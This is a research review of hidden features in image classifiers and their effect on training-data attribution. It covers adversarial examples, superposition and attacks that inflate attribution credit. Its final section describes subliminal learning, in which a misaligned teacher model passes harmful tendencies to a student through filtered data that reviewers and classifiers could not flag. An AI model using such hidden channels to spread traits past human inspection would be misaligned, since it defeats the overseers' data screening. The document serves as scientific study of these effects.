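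These sets still differ from the training sets on which people use attribution. Someone who sees a bird labelled "cat" near the top of a ranking can at least see that its label matches the network's answer. The attack also made the hidden pattern in each training image unusually strong, enough to change a network's answer. Under the fixed rule, no training image both looks like a cat and has the label "cat", so a bird doesn't have to outrank any such images, which is the hard part of the original puzzle. An ordinary training set contains thousands of them, and the experiments don't show that a bird could outrank them.

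Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy, but neither they, Nakkiran, nor the 2026 replication ran an attribution method on any of these sets. Their results show that the odd-looking images influenced the classifiers as a group, but not whether gradient-based scores would identify the individual images responsible.

### Faint traces of visible features

A small change to an image might slightly strengthen visible features as well as hidden ones. For example, if changing a picture of a dog so that a classifier labels it "aeroplane" also makes it a little bluer, a new network trained on such pictures could learn to associate blue skies with aeroplanes, as people do.

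Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this leakage could explain. Goh took ten features from a linear classifier that is provably robust to small changes, and trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images using only those ten. With random labels, the new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, well above chance. This is a lower bound on the leakage, because more complicated robust features could have leaked too. With the fixed rule, the classifier reached 6.8%, below chance, so Goh found no sign of leakage there.

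Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this worry was one reason they created the fixed-rule set. Robust features in that set point to the wrong class, and a small change cannot reverse them. The 43.7% from the fixed-rule set is therefore better evidence for hidden features than the 63.3% from random labels.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network trained only on unaltered photographs, all of them mislabelled, can also work on ordinary test images. Wallace concluded that training on the relabelled sets is a special case of learning from another model's errors.

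Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both cases probably involved the same process, which they described as passing on features. For example, a fairly accurate network that has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse in a field "frog". A second network trained on that label will also learn to associate green with frogs, which often gives the right answer. They argued that the second network could not have learned anything useful from the first network's errors if those errors had come from meaningless quirks.

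Wallace's result makes the relabelled sets look less artificial, since no adversary had strengthened any pattern in the photographs. But it also weakens the link between an apparently wrong label and an imperceptible pattern. Anyone can see a green background, so it is hidden only in the broader sense that people miss its relevance.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer contributed different evidence to the same exchange. Engstrom and colleagues report that Hendrycks and Gilmer trained networks on only the high-frequency part of images, the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people, and that the networks still learned to classify. The experiment involved no adversary or wrong labels, so it supports the premise independently of the relabelled sets.

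### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature. The method looks for a change that fools one particular network without fooling others. Let $f$ be the network under attack, $y$ the true class and $t$ the target class, and let $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ be ten more networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The attack minimises

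$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right answer. A pattern that really helps predict $t$ would probably influence all eleven networks, so the second term steers the attack away from such patterns.

The resulting images fooled $f$ 99.3% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a standard attack of the same size. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of image. A network trained on the standard images classified 33.2% of ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on the new images classified only 2.8% correctly and agreed with the shifted labels on 70.8%, so it had learned what the pictures visibly showed.

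In another experiment, a network became fragile although the data had no fragile pattern to learn. Nakkiran generated 10,000 images, each nearly all black or nearly all white, and mislabelled 10% of them. A simple rule separates the two classes perfectly and withstands very large changes to the images. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01 could fool it.

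Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis requires only that some do. They added that Nakkiran's images fit the trend they had found across architectures, in which adversarial examples that fool other networks are also useful for training new ones. That reply seems right, but Nakkiran's result still matters for attribution because it shows that we cannot infer that a network uses a hidden feature just because a tiny change to an image fools it.

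*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) measures the distinction by comparing the average output of four other networks before and after the image is altered. These networks are trained like the one under attack, but from different random starting points. The paper divides the change in their average output by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks respond to the altered image as they would to a real member of the new class. A score near 0 indicates what the paper calls an adversarial bug, a weakness specific to one network.

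For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the mix depended on the size of the attack. When no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of the brightness range, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share was 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255, and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small changes therefore tended to exploit quirks of one network, while slightly larger ones, still hard to see, almost always changed features that other networks also used.

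The network also responded differently to the two kinds of adversarial example when the images were randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured, as in training. It still gave the wrong answer for standard adversarial examples 95.1% of the time, but returned to the correct answer for 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method. A pattern that still works after these changes looks like something the network learned from many photographs. According to the paper, however, the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. Its measure also depends on separately trained networks learning similar things.

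It also questions how cleanly the robustified images separate robust features from non-robust ones. A network trained on them kept 42.2% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 changed features that the other networks shared, so non-robust features had returned despite the attempt to exclude them from the training images. The paper proposes that networks can build robust features out of fragile ones. If so, no training image can be purely robust, and its gradient will probably contain both kinds of feature.

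### Features that help only with labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything except predicting labels. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a classifier will associate it with a class. A backdoor predicts the label very well but gives no other information about the picture. In their view, a useful feature should help under many kinds of training.

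They built robustified and non-robust sets by the activation-matching method, and then trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The others were self-supervised, which means that the network learns from the images alone:

- In contrastive learning, it learns to recognise two altered copies of the same image.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches.
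- In diffusion, it removes noise, which is also how many image generators learn.

They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got with natural images.

On CIFAR-10, the robustified images scored at least 0.791 under all four kinds of training, while the non-robust images scored as low as 0.307. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where the non-robust images scored 0.645 with labels but 0.141 with diffusion, compared with 0.880 and 0.861 for the robustified images. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between kinds of training, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

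The experiment may exaggerate the difference. A non-robust image visibly shows its random starting photograph, and only a faint pattern in it corresponds to the label. A network trained without labels will probably learn the far more prominent visible content, leaving the linear classifier little information about the label. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that such networks learn no faint patterns of their own from natural images. However, Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks, and found that those failed to transfer too.

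For attribution, the objection narrows the premise more than it undermines it. A shortcut that a classifier uses still affects that classifier's gradients, even if it wouldn't help any other model. But a hidden feature found in a classifier is poor evidence about image generators or language models, which don't learn mainly by matching pictures to labels.

### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain adversarial examples by how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which activating one feature also seems to slightly activate features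 whose directions overlap with its own.

Natural images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small. An adversary can increase it by raising many features slightly. If 50 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.01 per feature to the apparent strength of "cat", or 0.5 in total. The change to the image looks like noise because it consists of many unrelated features at low strength.

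Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more the networks used superposition and the easier they were to attack. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, tools that try to split a network's activations into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18 networks more accurately, which suggests that the features in those networks overlap less. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean ones did, about 351 compared with 126 in the last stage of the network.

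They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not show that it causes the fragility there or rule out other causes. For the relabelled sets, they propose that an attack encodes combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from these, but they did not test this by experiment. Networks with other architectures also learn from the same images, which the proposal can explain only if different networks overlap their features in similar ways.

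If superposition does matter, it gives attribution a problem that Ilyas and colleagues' account does not. Suppose a training image activates one feature with strength $\alpha$ along direction $u$, and the target activates another with strength $\alpha'$ along direction $u'$. The activation part of their gradient product is then

$$\alpha'\alpha\,(u'^{\top}u),$$

which is not zero if the directions overlap, even though the images have no feature in common. The training image could have real influence, because training on it changes weights that the target also uses. But a search for the shared pattern would find nothing, since the connection exists only in how the network stores its features.

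### Predictive artifacts

Even a pattern that helps classify new photographs may not be a property of the things in them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has relied too much on dividing patterns into signal and noise. Artifacts, a third category, are useful for prediction but come partly from how a system processes its input.

Lens flare is Buckner's simplest example. A flare in a photograph reliably indicates the light source's position and brightness, but most of the flare's visible properties come from the lens. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical counterpart. Adding up smooth waves to approximate a signal that has a sudden jump produces an overshoot next to the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's height. A classifier's non-robust features could be similar by-products of its own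 processing.

Buckner does not conclude that patterns people cannot see are artifacts. Some birds see colours that most people cannot, and plumage that looks dull to us may be vivid to them. A classifier might likewise detect real differences that people miss. Whether something counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. For example, a film director who adds lens flares deliberately would not consider them flaws.

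To tell the cases apart, Buckner proposes working out which design choices produce which features, and checking whether the same feature appears under many different methods. Another test is whether acting on the feature changes anything in the world. Existing experiments partly check whether features appear under different methods. Non-robust features recur across random starting points and architectures, which is evidence against their being accidents of a single network. But in Li and colleagues' tests, they largely failed to carry over to other kinds of training, as we might expect of an artifact of learning from labels.

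Attribution can be correct whether the shared pattern is a real property of cats or an artifact, because either can make a training image influential if the network relies on it. If the pattern is a real property, people may learn something about cats that they had overlooked from the odd-looking training image, but if it is an artifact, they learn only how this kind of network works.

### How much of the premise survives

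There is good evidence that image classifiers trained with labels use features people cannot see. The strongest evidence is the fixed-rule result, which leaked visible features don't explain. Other researchers have reproduced it, and it does not depend on one architecture. Superposition and artifacts are competing explanations of what the patterns are, but both are consistent with classifiers responding to them.

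It is less clear how much hidden features matter when visible ones are also available. Adversarial training discourages networks from using non-robust features, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, so most photographs contain enough robust information to classify them. But ordinary training does not favour that information, and in Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-rule set the hidden patterns had more influence than the visible ones. Nakkiran found the opposite with a standard attack that limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change. That network agreed with the true labels on 23.7% of test images and with the misleading visible features on 40.4%. Which kind of feature has more influence seems to depend on how strongly each appears in the training images, and in the relabelled sets an attack had set that strength artificially.

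## Experiments that alter images or networks and compare influence

Utrera and colleagues compared a standard network with an adversarially trained one, using ordinary, correctly labelled photographs in which no attack had strengthened any pattern. Their comparison is the most direct published test of whether influential images look more like the target when training discourages a network from using features people cannot see.

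### Influence in standard and adversarially trained networks

Utrera and colleagues started with two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One had ordinary training, and the other was trained on images with worst-case changes of length up to 3, where a change of length 3 spread evenly shifts each pixel value by about 0.8% of the brightness range. Utrera and colleagues then retrained only the last nine convolutional layers and the output layer of each network, using ordinary training on the same 3,200 CIFAR-10 images. Finally, they used influence functions to estimate how much each of these 3,200 images had affected the prediction for each test image.

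| | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential image has the test image's label | 55.1% | 78.6% |
| At least three of the top five have it | 53.8% | 77.3% |
| Accuracy on test images | 83.8% | 87.6% |

A random training image would share the test image's label about 10% of the time. The difference in accuracy is too small to explain the 23.5-point gap directly. The standard network misclassified an extra 3.8% of the test images, so even if its top image had the wrong label for every one of those, that would account for only 3.8 points.

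There is less evidence that the images also looked more alike. Utrera and colleagues showed one randomly selected test image from each class beside each network's most influential training image. For a blue car, the adversarially trained network's top image was a similar blue car, and the standard network's was a red truck. For an orange truck, the adversarially trained network's top image was a similar orange truck, and the standard network's was a blue and white truck. They quantified the resemblance using the label percentages and did not ask people to rate it.

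Label agreement is a poor substitute for resemblance. By label, the blue and white truck matches the orange truck, but the red truck doesn't match the blue car. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) looked for images whose scores across all the classes were similar to those of a starting image. In an adversarially trained network, these neighbours closely matched the starting image in colour and shape. In a standard network they looked diverse, but most still belonged to the same class. The comparison used the networks' outputs rather than influence scores, but it fits the prediction and suggests that label agreement could understate a difference in resemblance.

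*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) treats matching labels as a minimum requirement for explaining a prediction by example, since users won't accept "this is a cat because a similar training image was a dog". Some measures of relevance fail even this test. However, a mismatched label doesn't necessarily mean that the score is wrong or that the images share a hidden feature. In Koh and Liang's experiment, training images of dogs helped a network recognise a fish by providing a contrast.

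Influential images sometimes look the way people expect. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) shows a handwritten 0 whose most helpful training images are other well-formed 0s and occasionally a 6. For a photograph of a samosa, the most helpful images are samosas with the same triangular shape and golden-brown colour, and the harmful ones include gyoza and apple pie.

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls such displays unscientific "eye tests". Readers rarely know a dataset well enough to tell whether the method overlooked many images more similar to the target. People also tend to see the resemblance they expect. These criticisms apply equally to Utrera and colleagues' ten test images and to the samosas.

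### Other explanations for the gap

Adversarial training changes a network's use of visible features as well as hidden ones. Utrera and colleagues found that it made their network rely more on shape and less on texture. They tested this with Stylized ImageNet, a set of pictures with intact shapes but misleading textures. After some retraining on these pictures, the adversarially trained network classified 64.2% correctly and the standard one 36.1%. Texture is usually visible. If the standard network matched the blue car to the red truck by the texture of their paintwork, a person who looked for the connection could see it, and the feature would be hidden only in the broader sense.

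The adversarially trained network may also have been better suited to CIFAR-10. If a network groups images of the same class closely, influential training images will tend to share the test image's label, whatever features the network uses to group them. Utrera and colleagues could have reduced this problem by comparing networks of similar accuracy. They retrained the standard network on 6,400 images instead of 3,200, which brought its accuracy to 87.3%, close to the adversarially trained network's 87.6%, but they did not report influence scores for that version.

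Retraining could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The second round used unaltered images, so the retrained layers could pick up non-robust features again. Utrera and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining more of a network's layers made it less robust. If the adversarially trained network regained some hidden features, the experiment would underestimate their effect on the ranking.

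The curvature correction may also have magnified noise, perhaps more in one network than in the other. Utrera and colleagues inverted the Hessian using every singular value above $10^{-20}$, which is almost no damping, and values that small are usually far below the rounding error of computer arithmetic. They don't specify which parameters the Hessian covered. The nine retrained convolutional layers have about 15 million parameters, so a full Hessian would have more than $10^{14}$ entries. The calculation may therefore have covered only the output layer, in which case the scores would have missed features that affected only the gradients of earlier layers.

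Large gradients could also produce the gap. If the standard network fitted nearly all of its 3,200 training images, a few poorly fitted ones might have ranked first for many test images regardless of class. A count of how often each training image ranked first would reveal this, but Utrera and colleagues did not report one.

No replication of the influence comparison appears to have been published. Utrera and colleagues discuss a separate study that confirmed their main result about transfer learning, but it used different experiments. The gap in label agreement is large and in the predicted direction, but it comes from one pair of pretrained networks and one dataset. Hidden features are only one of several possible causes of the gap.

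### Input gradients in the two kinds of network

Researchers have studied the same contrast much more thoroughly with input gradients, which look like noise in standard networks but follow visible features in adversarially trained ones. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that matter for the task.

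Their test, DiffROAR, first ranks the pixel values in every image by the size of their gradient. It keeps the top $k$ per cent, sets the rest to zero, trains a new network on the resulting images, and measures its accuracy on test images masked in the same way. Then it does the same with the bottom $k$ per cent. The score is the difference:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k).$$

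A random ranking would score about zero. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for classifying images than those with the largest. Adversarially trained ResNets scored above zero, and training against larger changes raised their scores further. The pattern was less consistent in simpler networks. On photographs of house numbers, a standard network with two hidden layers also scored above zero, though an adversarially trained one did better.

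The standard ResNets' negative DiffROAR scores suggest that input gradients are a poor guide to where the useful information is, not that the gradients pointed to hidden features. DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn, and a new network can learn from patterns that people cannot see. If the pixels with the largest gradients had held most of the useful hidden patterns, they should have scored well. The masking may also have lowered the scores by breaking up patterns that spread over many pixels.

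Shah and colleagues used a dataset they called BlockMNIST to find a different explanation for the misleading gradients. Each picture has one block containing a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and another containing a meaningless square pattern. The blocks are stacked in random order. Standard networks classified 99.99% of test pictures correctly and almost never changed their answer when the meaningless block was blanked out, so they were relying on the digit. Yet their input gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

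When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one picture also marks places where useful features appear in other pictures. They call this feature leakage, which is unrelated to the leakage Goh measured in the relabelled sets. They also proved that it can happen in a simplified version of the task, for a very wide network with one hidden layer. That network's gradient has the same size at every position where the signal could appear and is zero elsewhere.

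An input gradient can therefore look wrong to people even when a network relies entirely on a visible feature. The simplified task also shows why this doesn't carry over directly to training-data attribution. In a fully connected first layer, the weights on a zero input have zero gradient, even if the input gradient there is large. So leakage can make the input-gradient map misleading without adding anything to the first layer's part of an attribution score at positions where the input is zero.

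Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients that make visual sense to people. Following such a gradient far enough to raise an image's "cat" score should give the image features that look like a cat's. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* found that large changes made this way to an adversarially trained network's inputs produced pictures that resembled the new class. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that integrated gradients, another kind of pixel attribution, picked out whole objects more often in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones.

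Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found a similar link without adversarial training, so these results may not be peculiar to that method. They trained classifiers on unaltered images and added a penalty when the input gradient for a class pointed away from a chosen reference direction. In one version, that direction led from the image towards the average image of the class. In another, it came from a diffusion model. The resulting classifiers had visually meaningful gradients and were much harder to fool than standard ones, and their robustness increased as their gradients became better aligned.

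Ganz and colleagues note that there is no agreed measure of perceptual alignment, so they too judged it by looking at altered images. But their classifiers, which became robust without adversarial training, could help with the confounds in Utrera and colleagues' experiment. Nobody appears to have tested whether influential images also look more like the target in such networks. If they do, the effect would be harder to attribute to adversarial training.

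### Invisible changes to training images

Other researchers kept the network's design fixed and changed the images. Koh and Liang altered training photographs in their dog-or-fish task, retrained the network's top layer and checked whether its answers changed. The network had originally classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each of these, they looked for changes to the training set that would reverse the answer:

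- Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough for 335 test photographs, or 57%.
- Altering two was enough for 77%.
- Altering ten was enough for all but one.

The changes were smaller than most adversarial changes. Saving the altered images at 8 bits per colour value, the precision of most image files, would have erased the changes. Koh and Liang used the mixed derivative of the loss to choose the changes separately for each test photograph. In a further test, they targeted 30 photographs of one dog together, and a single altered training image made the network misclassify 16 of them.

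That training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the network was less confident about it than about any other. Such an ambiguous image has a large loss and therefore a large gradient. Koh and Liang also found that the changes moved the images' features along directions where the training data varied little, which caused the top layer to overfit along those directions. They expected the effect to weaken as the number of training images grows. Freezing all but the top layer also matters, because the frozen layers could not adapt to the altered images.

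Koh and Liang retrained the network, so their result concerns real influence and not just a score. It shows that a property people cannot see in one training image can determine the network's answer for another image, even if the two share nothing a person would notice.

### Invisible changes to the target

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, altered the test images rather than the training images. They retrained the top layer of the same kind of network on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers, which it did with 97.5% accuracy. They then slightly altered 200 test photographs to reduce the influence of the three training images that had ranked highest, changing no colour value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale.

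The network's answers stayed the same and its confidence changed by less than 5% on average, but an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. Across the whole training set, the influence scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. For one picture of a sunflower, the top training images changed from similar-looking sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, although the network became even more confident that the picture showed a sunflower.

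Ghorbani and colleagues did not check the new scores by retraining the network without those roses, but the roses probably did become more influential for the altered photograph. The retrained model again amounts to a logistic regression, and Koh and Liang found that influence functions closely match retraining for such models.

Random noise of about the same size had much less effect. It lowered the rank correlation between the old and new scores to about 0.8 and usually left the top images in place. Ghorbani and colleagues explain the difference by the number of inputs. Take a simple network whose output is $g(w^\top x)$ for some smooth function $g$. They calculate that a small change $\delta$ to the input changes each entry of the parameter gradient by the fraction

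$$w^\top\delta\;\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

Suppose an image has 250,000 values and each weight has size $1/\sqrt{250{,}000}=0.002$. If we shift every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the shifts add up to $w^\top\delta = 500\,\varepsilon$. If we choose the directions at random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical size of $w^\top\delta$ is only $\varepsilon$. A coordinated change can thus have 500 times the effect of noise that alters each value by the same amount.

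This formula explains why a coordinated change can have a large effect, but not why the ranking changes. The fraction is the same for every parameter, so all the influence scores would grow or shrink together. To reorder them, the change has to alter the gradient's direction, for example by changing the mix of features that the frozen layers compute. In the flower network, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the change that most affected a training image's influence was usually almost at right angles to the change that most affected the loss, which explains how the network's prediction could stay the same.

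The weak effect of random noise is reassuring for people who use attribution, since graininess in a photograph is unlikely to replace the top-ranked images. But it provides little evidence about hidden features, because a predictive pattern in natural photographs would be coordinated across many pixels, and random noise almost never contains much of any particular pattern.

### Inflated credit for altered data

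Some researchers have proposed paying people for training data according to its measured influence, which would give contributors a reason to inflate the measurements. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, tested how much invisible changes to the data could inflate them. In their setting, the 100 training examples with the highest scores for each validation example receive one credit each, and a contributor's share is the fraction of all credits that go to their data. In three of the experiments, one contributor supplied 100 of the 11,000 training images, or about 0.9%.

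Wang and colleagues considered a contributor who knows what the developer's data and training method are like, and another who can only send inputs to an earlier version of the model and see its predictions. They also tried random noise under the same size limit.

| Task and attribution method | Unaltered | Random noise | Altered, knowing the data | Altered, seeing only predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
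| Handwritten digits, logistic regression, influence function | 0.98% | 0.97% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network, TRAK | 1.12% | 1.17% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, TRAK | 0.95% | 1.25% | 2.13% | 1.76% |

Across all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the altered data received between 1.9 and 6.4 times its original share. They describe the effect of random noise as negligible, which is accurate for the handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, however, noise alone raised the share by about a third, so the design of the changes does not account for all of the increase there.

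The inflation also appeared outside gradient-based scores, with Data Shapley, which values an example by how much it improves models trained on different subsets of the data. In a small text generator trained on Shakespeare, altered passages received 2.6 times their original share under TRAK. But those changes replaced words, so a reader could see them, even if they seemed harmless.

Wang and colleagues explain the results by noting that outliers tend to be influential. Their changes made the model less confident about an image's correct label, which increased the image's loss and therefore the length of its gradient. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, changing $k$ of $n$ training examples and retraining shifts the scores by an amount of order $k/n$. So if the contributor changed only a small part of the data, an altered image that scores highly on the old model will still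 score highly on the new one.

This explanation doesn't require the altered images to share a hidden feature with the images they gained credit from. Large gradients also explain the breadth of the effect better than a match with particular targets does. After the changes, 98% of validation images in the logistic regression had more of the contributor's images among their top 100. An investigator who found one of these images near the top of a ranking would see an ordinary, correctly labelled digit and might suspect a hidden connection to the target, even though the image ranked highly mainly because it was hard for the model to classify.

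In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi found a similar weakness in memorization scores, which estimate how much a model's answer for an example depends on having trained on that example. They could manipulate the scores across a range of image classification tasks, including when the scores were computed with the best available approximations.

### Why small changes have large effects

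Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, measured a property of trained networks that helps explain this sensitivity. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, retrained its output layer on CIFAR-10, and examined the scores that TRAK gives. If $\phi(z)$ is the gradient of the network's output for an example $z$, the score is

$$\phi(z')^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z)=\sum_k\frac{1}{\mu_k}\,\big(\phi(z')^\top u_k\big)\big(\phi(z)^\top u_k\big).$$

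Here $Q$ is the average of $\phi\,\phi^\top$ over the training set plus damping. Its eigenvectors $u_k$ are independent directions in the space of gradients, and each eigenvalue $\mu_k$ measures how strongly the training data vary along $u_k$. The score compares the two examples along each direction and divides the result by $\mu_k$.

The largest eigenvalue was about 271,000 times the smallest. This ratio is the matrix's condition number, and a matrix with such a high one is called ill-conditioned. If a target has equal components along the directions with the smallest and largest eigenvalues, moving a training example's gradient along the first changes the score about 271,000 times as much as moving it the same distance along the second. Koh and Liang's altered images moved in directions of low variation, where a gradient change of a given size has a larger effect on the score.

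Li and colleagues also calculated how many comparisons between training examples were guaranteed to keep the same order if the training data changed slightly. They could guarantee none when they measured the change by ordinary distance, but 68.7% when they used a distance that divides by the same eigenvalues as the score. The TRAK scores are the same in both cases, so they are no more stable. The percentage rises because the second distance counts a small move in a direction of low variation as a large change, so fewer such moves fall within the limit.

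Both figures are worst-case bounds. The 0% means that the mathematics cannot rule out a reversal, not that every ranking would change. Li and colleagues measured distances between gradients and did not test which sensitive directions correspond to changes people cannot see in an image. Their result explains how a small change in a network's features can have a large effect on a score, but connecting those features to invisible patterns in pixels requires other evidence.

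The sensitive directions also reveal mistakes in the data. Li and colleagues gave 5,000 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and calculated each image's score with itself as the target. This self-score is large when the image's gradient is unusual for the training set. The 20% of images with the highest self-scores included 94.1% of the mislabelled ones. So when an odd image ranks high because of a direction with little variation, a wrong label is one of the first things to check for.

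### From sensitivity to natural influence

The studies of altered images are evidence that attribution is sensitive to changes people cannot see. Koh and Liang's retraining shows that such changes can also affect a model's actual answers. But these results don't show that the influence of unaltered images usually comes from invisible features, because an experimenter can add much more of a pattern than natural images contain.

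A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose gradients vary along a wide direction with variance 1 and along a narrow one with variance 0.0001. A typical target and a typical training example have components of about 1 in the wide direction and 0.01 in the narrow one. If the signs match, each direction adds the same amount to the corrected score:

$$\frac{1\times1}{1}=1,\qquad \frac{0.01\times0.01}{0.0001}=1.$$

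Changing the training example's gradient by 0.1 in the wide direction adds 0.1 to the score, while the same change in the narrow direction adds 10. The score is 100 times as sensitive to the narrow direction, although both directions contribute equally in natural data. We therefore learn almost nothing about a direction's natural contribution by measuring the score's sensitivity to it.

In Koh and Liang's experiment, the test photographs were unaltered, so their features must already have had some component along the directions that carried the influence. That component may have been small, since almost any image has a small component along almost any direction, and the altered training image could have supplied the rest of the influence. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment, the training images were unaltered, and the same reasoning applies with the roles of the training and test images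 swapped. Neither experiment shows that two natural images match strongly enough along such a direction for one to rank near the top in influence on the other.

Utrera and colleagues ranked natural images, so their comparison is more relevant to the second conclusion, despite its confounds. A stronger test would remove a naturally occurring hidden pattern from influential training images without changing their visible content or the model's error on them, then retrain the model and measure the effect. In Ilyas and colleagues' control experiment, leaving out the hidden patterns changed what the network learned, but those patterns came from an attack.

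## Language models that learn traits from data showing no sign of them

Subliminal learning is the clearest evidence that language models, like image classifiers, learn from patterns people miss. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from teacher-written data that shows no sign of the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Nature* published the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

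### The number experiment

The main experiment had five steps:

1. Cloud and colleagues took a language model and told it that it loved owls. They did this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. This model was the teacher.
2. They gave the teacher short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them.
3. They discarded every answer that broke a strict number format.
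4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. This copy was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. The figure was 12% for control students, who also trained on numbers but whose teacher had no favourite, so number training alone can't explain the difference.

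The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. One teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Cloud and colleagues kept only its correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but a student trained on them still became misaligned. Students of aligned teachers did not. Number lists from a misaligned teacher had the same effect, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

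Cloud and colleagues then looked for signs of the traits in the filtered data. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that even hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt did not give the model the trait. They add that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, so no particular number stands for owls.

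The trait also did not pass between unrelated models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. If the lists had contained a subtle reference to owls, we would expect other models to learn from it too.

Cloud and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The student started with the same weights as its teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's values on three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. It learned to recognise digits, even though it was never trained on pictures of digits or on the teacher's scores for the ten digits. zroe1 explains in *zroe1's Shortform* that such a student picks up roughly three directions of what the teacher learned, and that more extra outputs would give a closer approximation.

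### Why any teacher output moves the student

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and the teacher start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small gradient step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are about.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's trait came from a small change $\Delta$ to the shared starting parameters. For some input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its loss gradient is about $-J^{\top}J\Delta$, and a step of size $\eta$ moves its parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. To check whether this goes towards the teacher, take the dot product with $\Delta$:

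$$\eta\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

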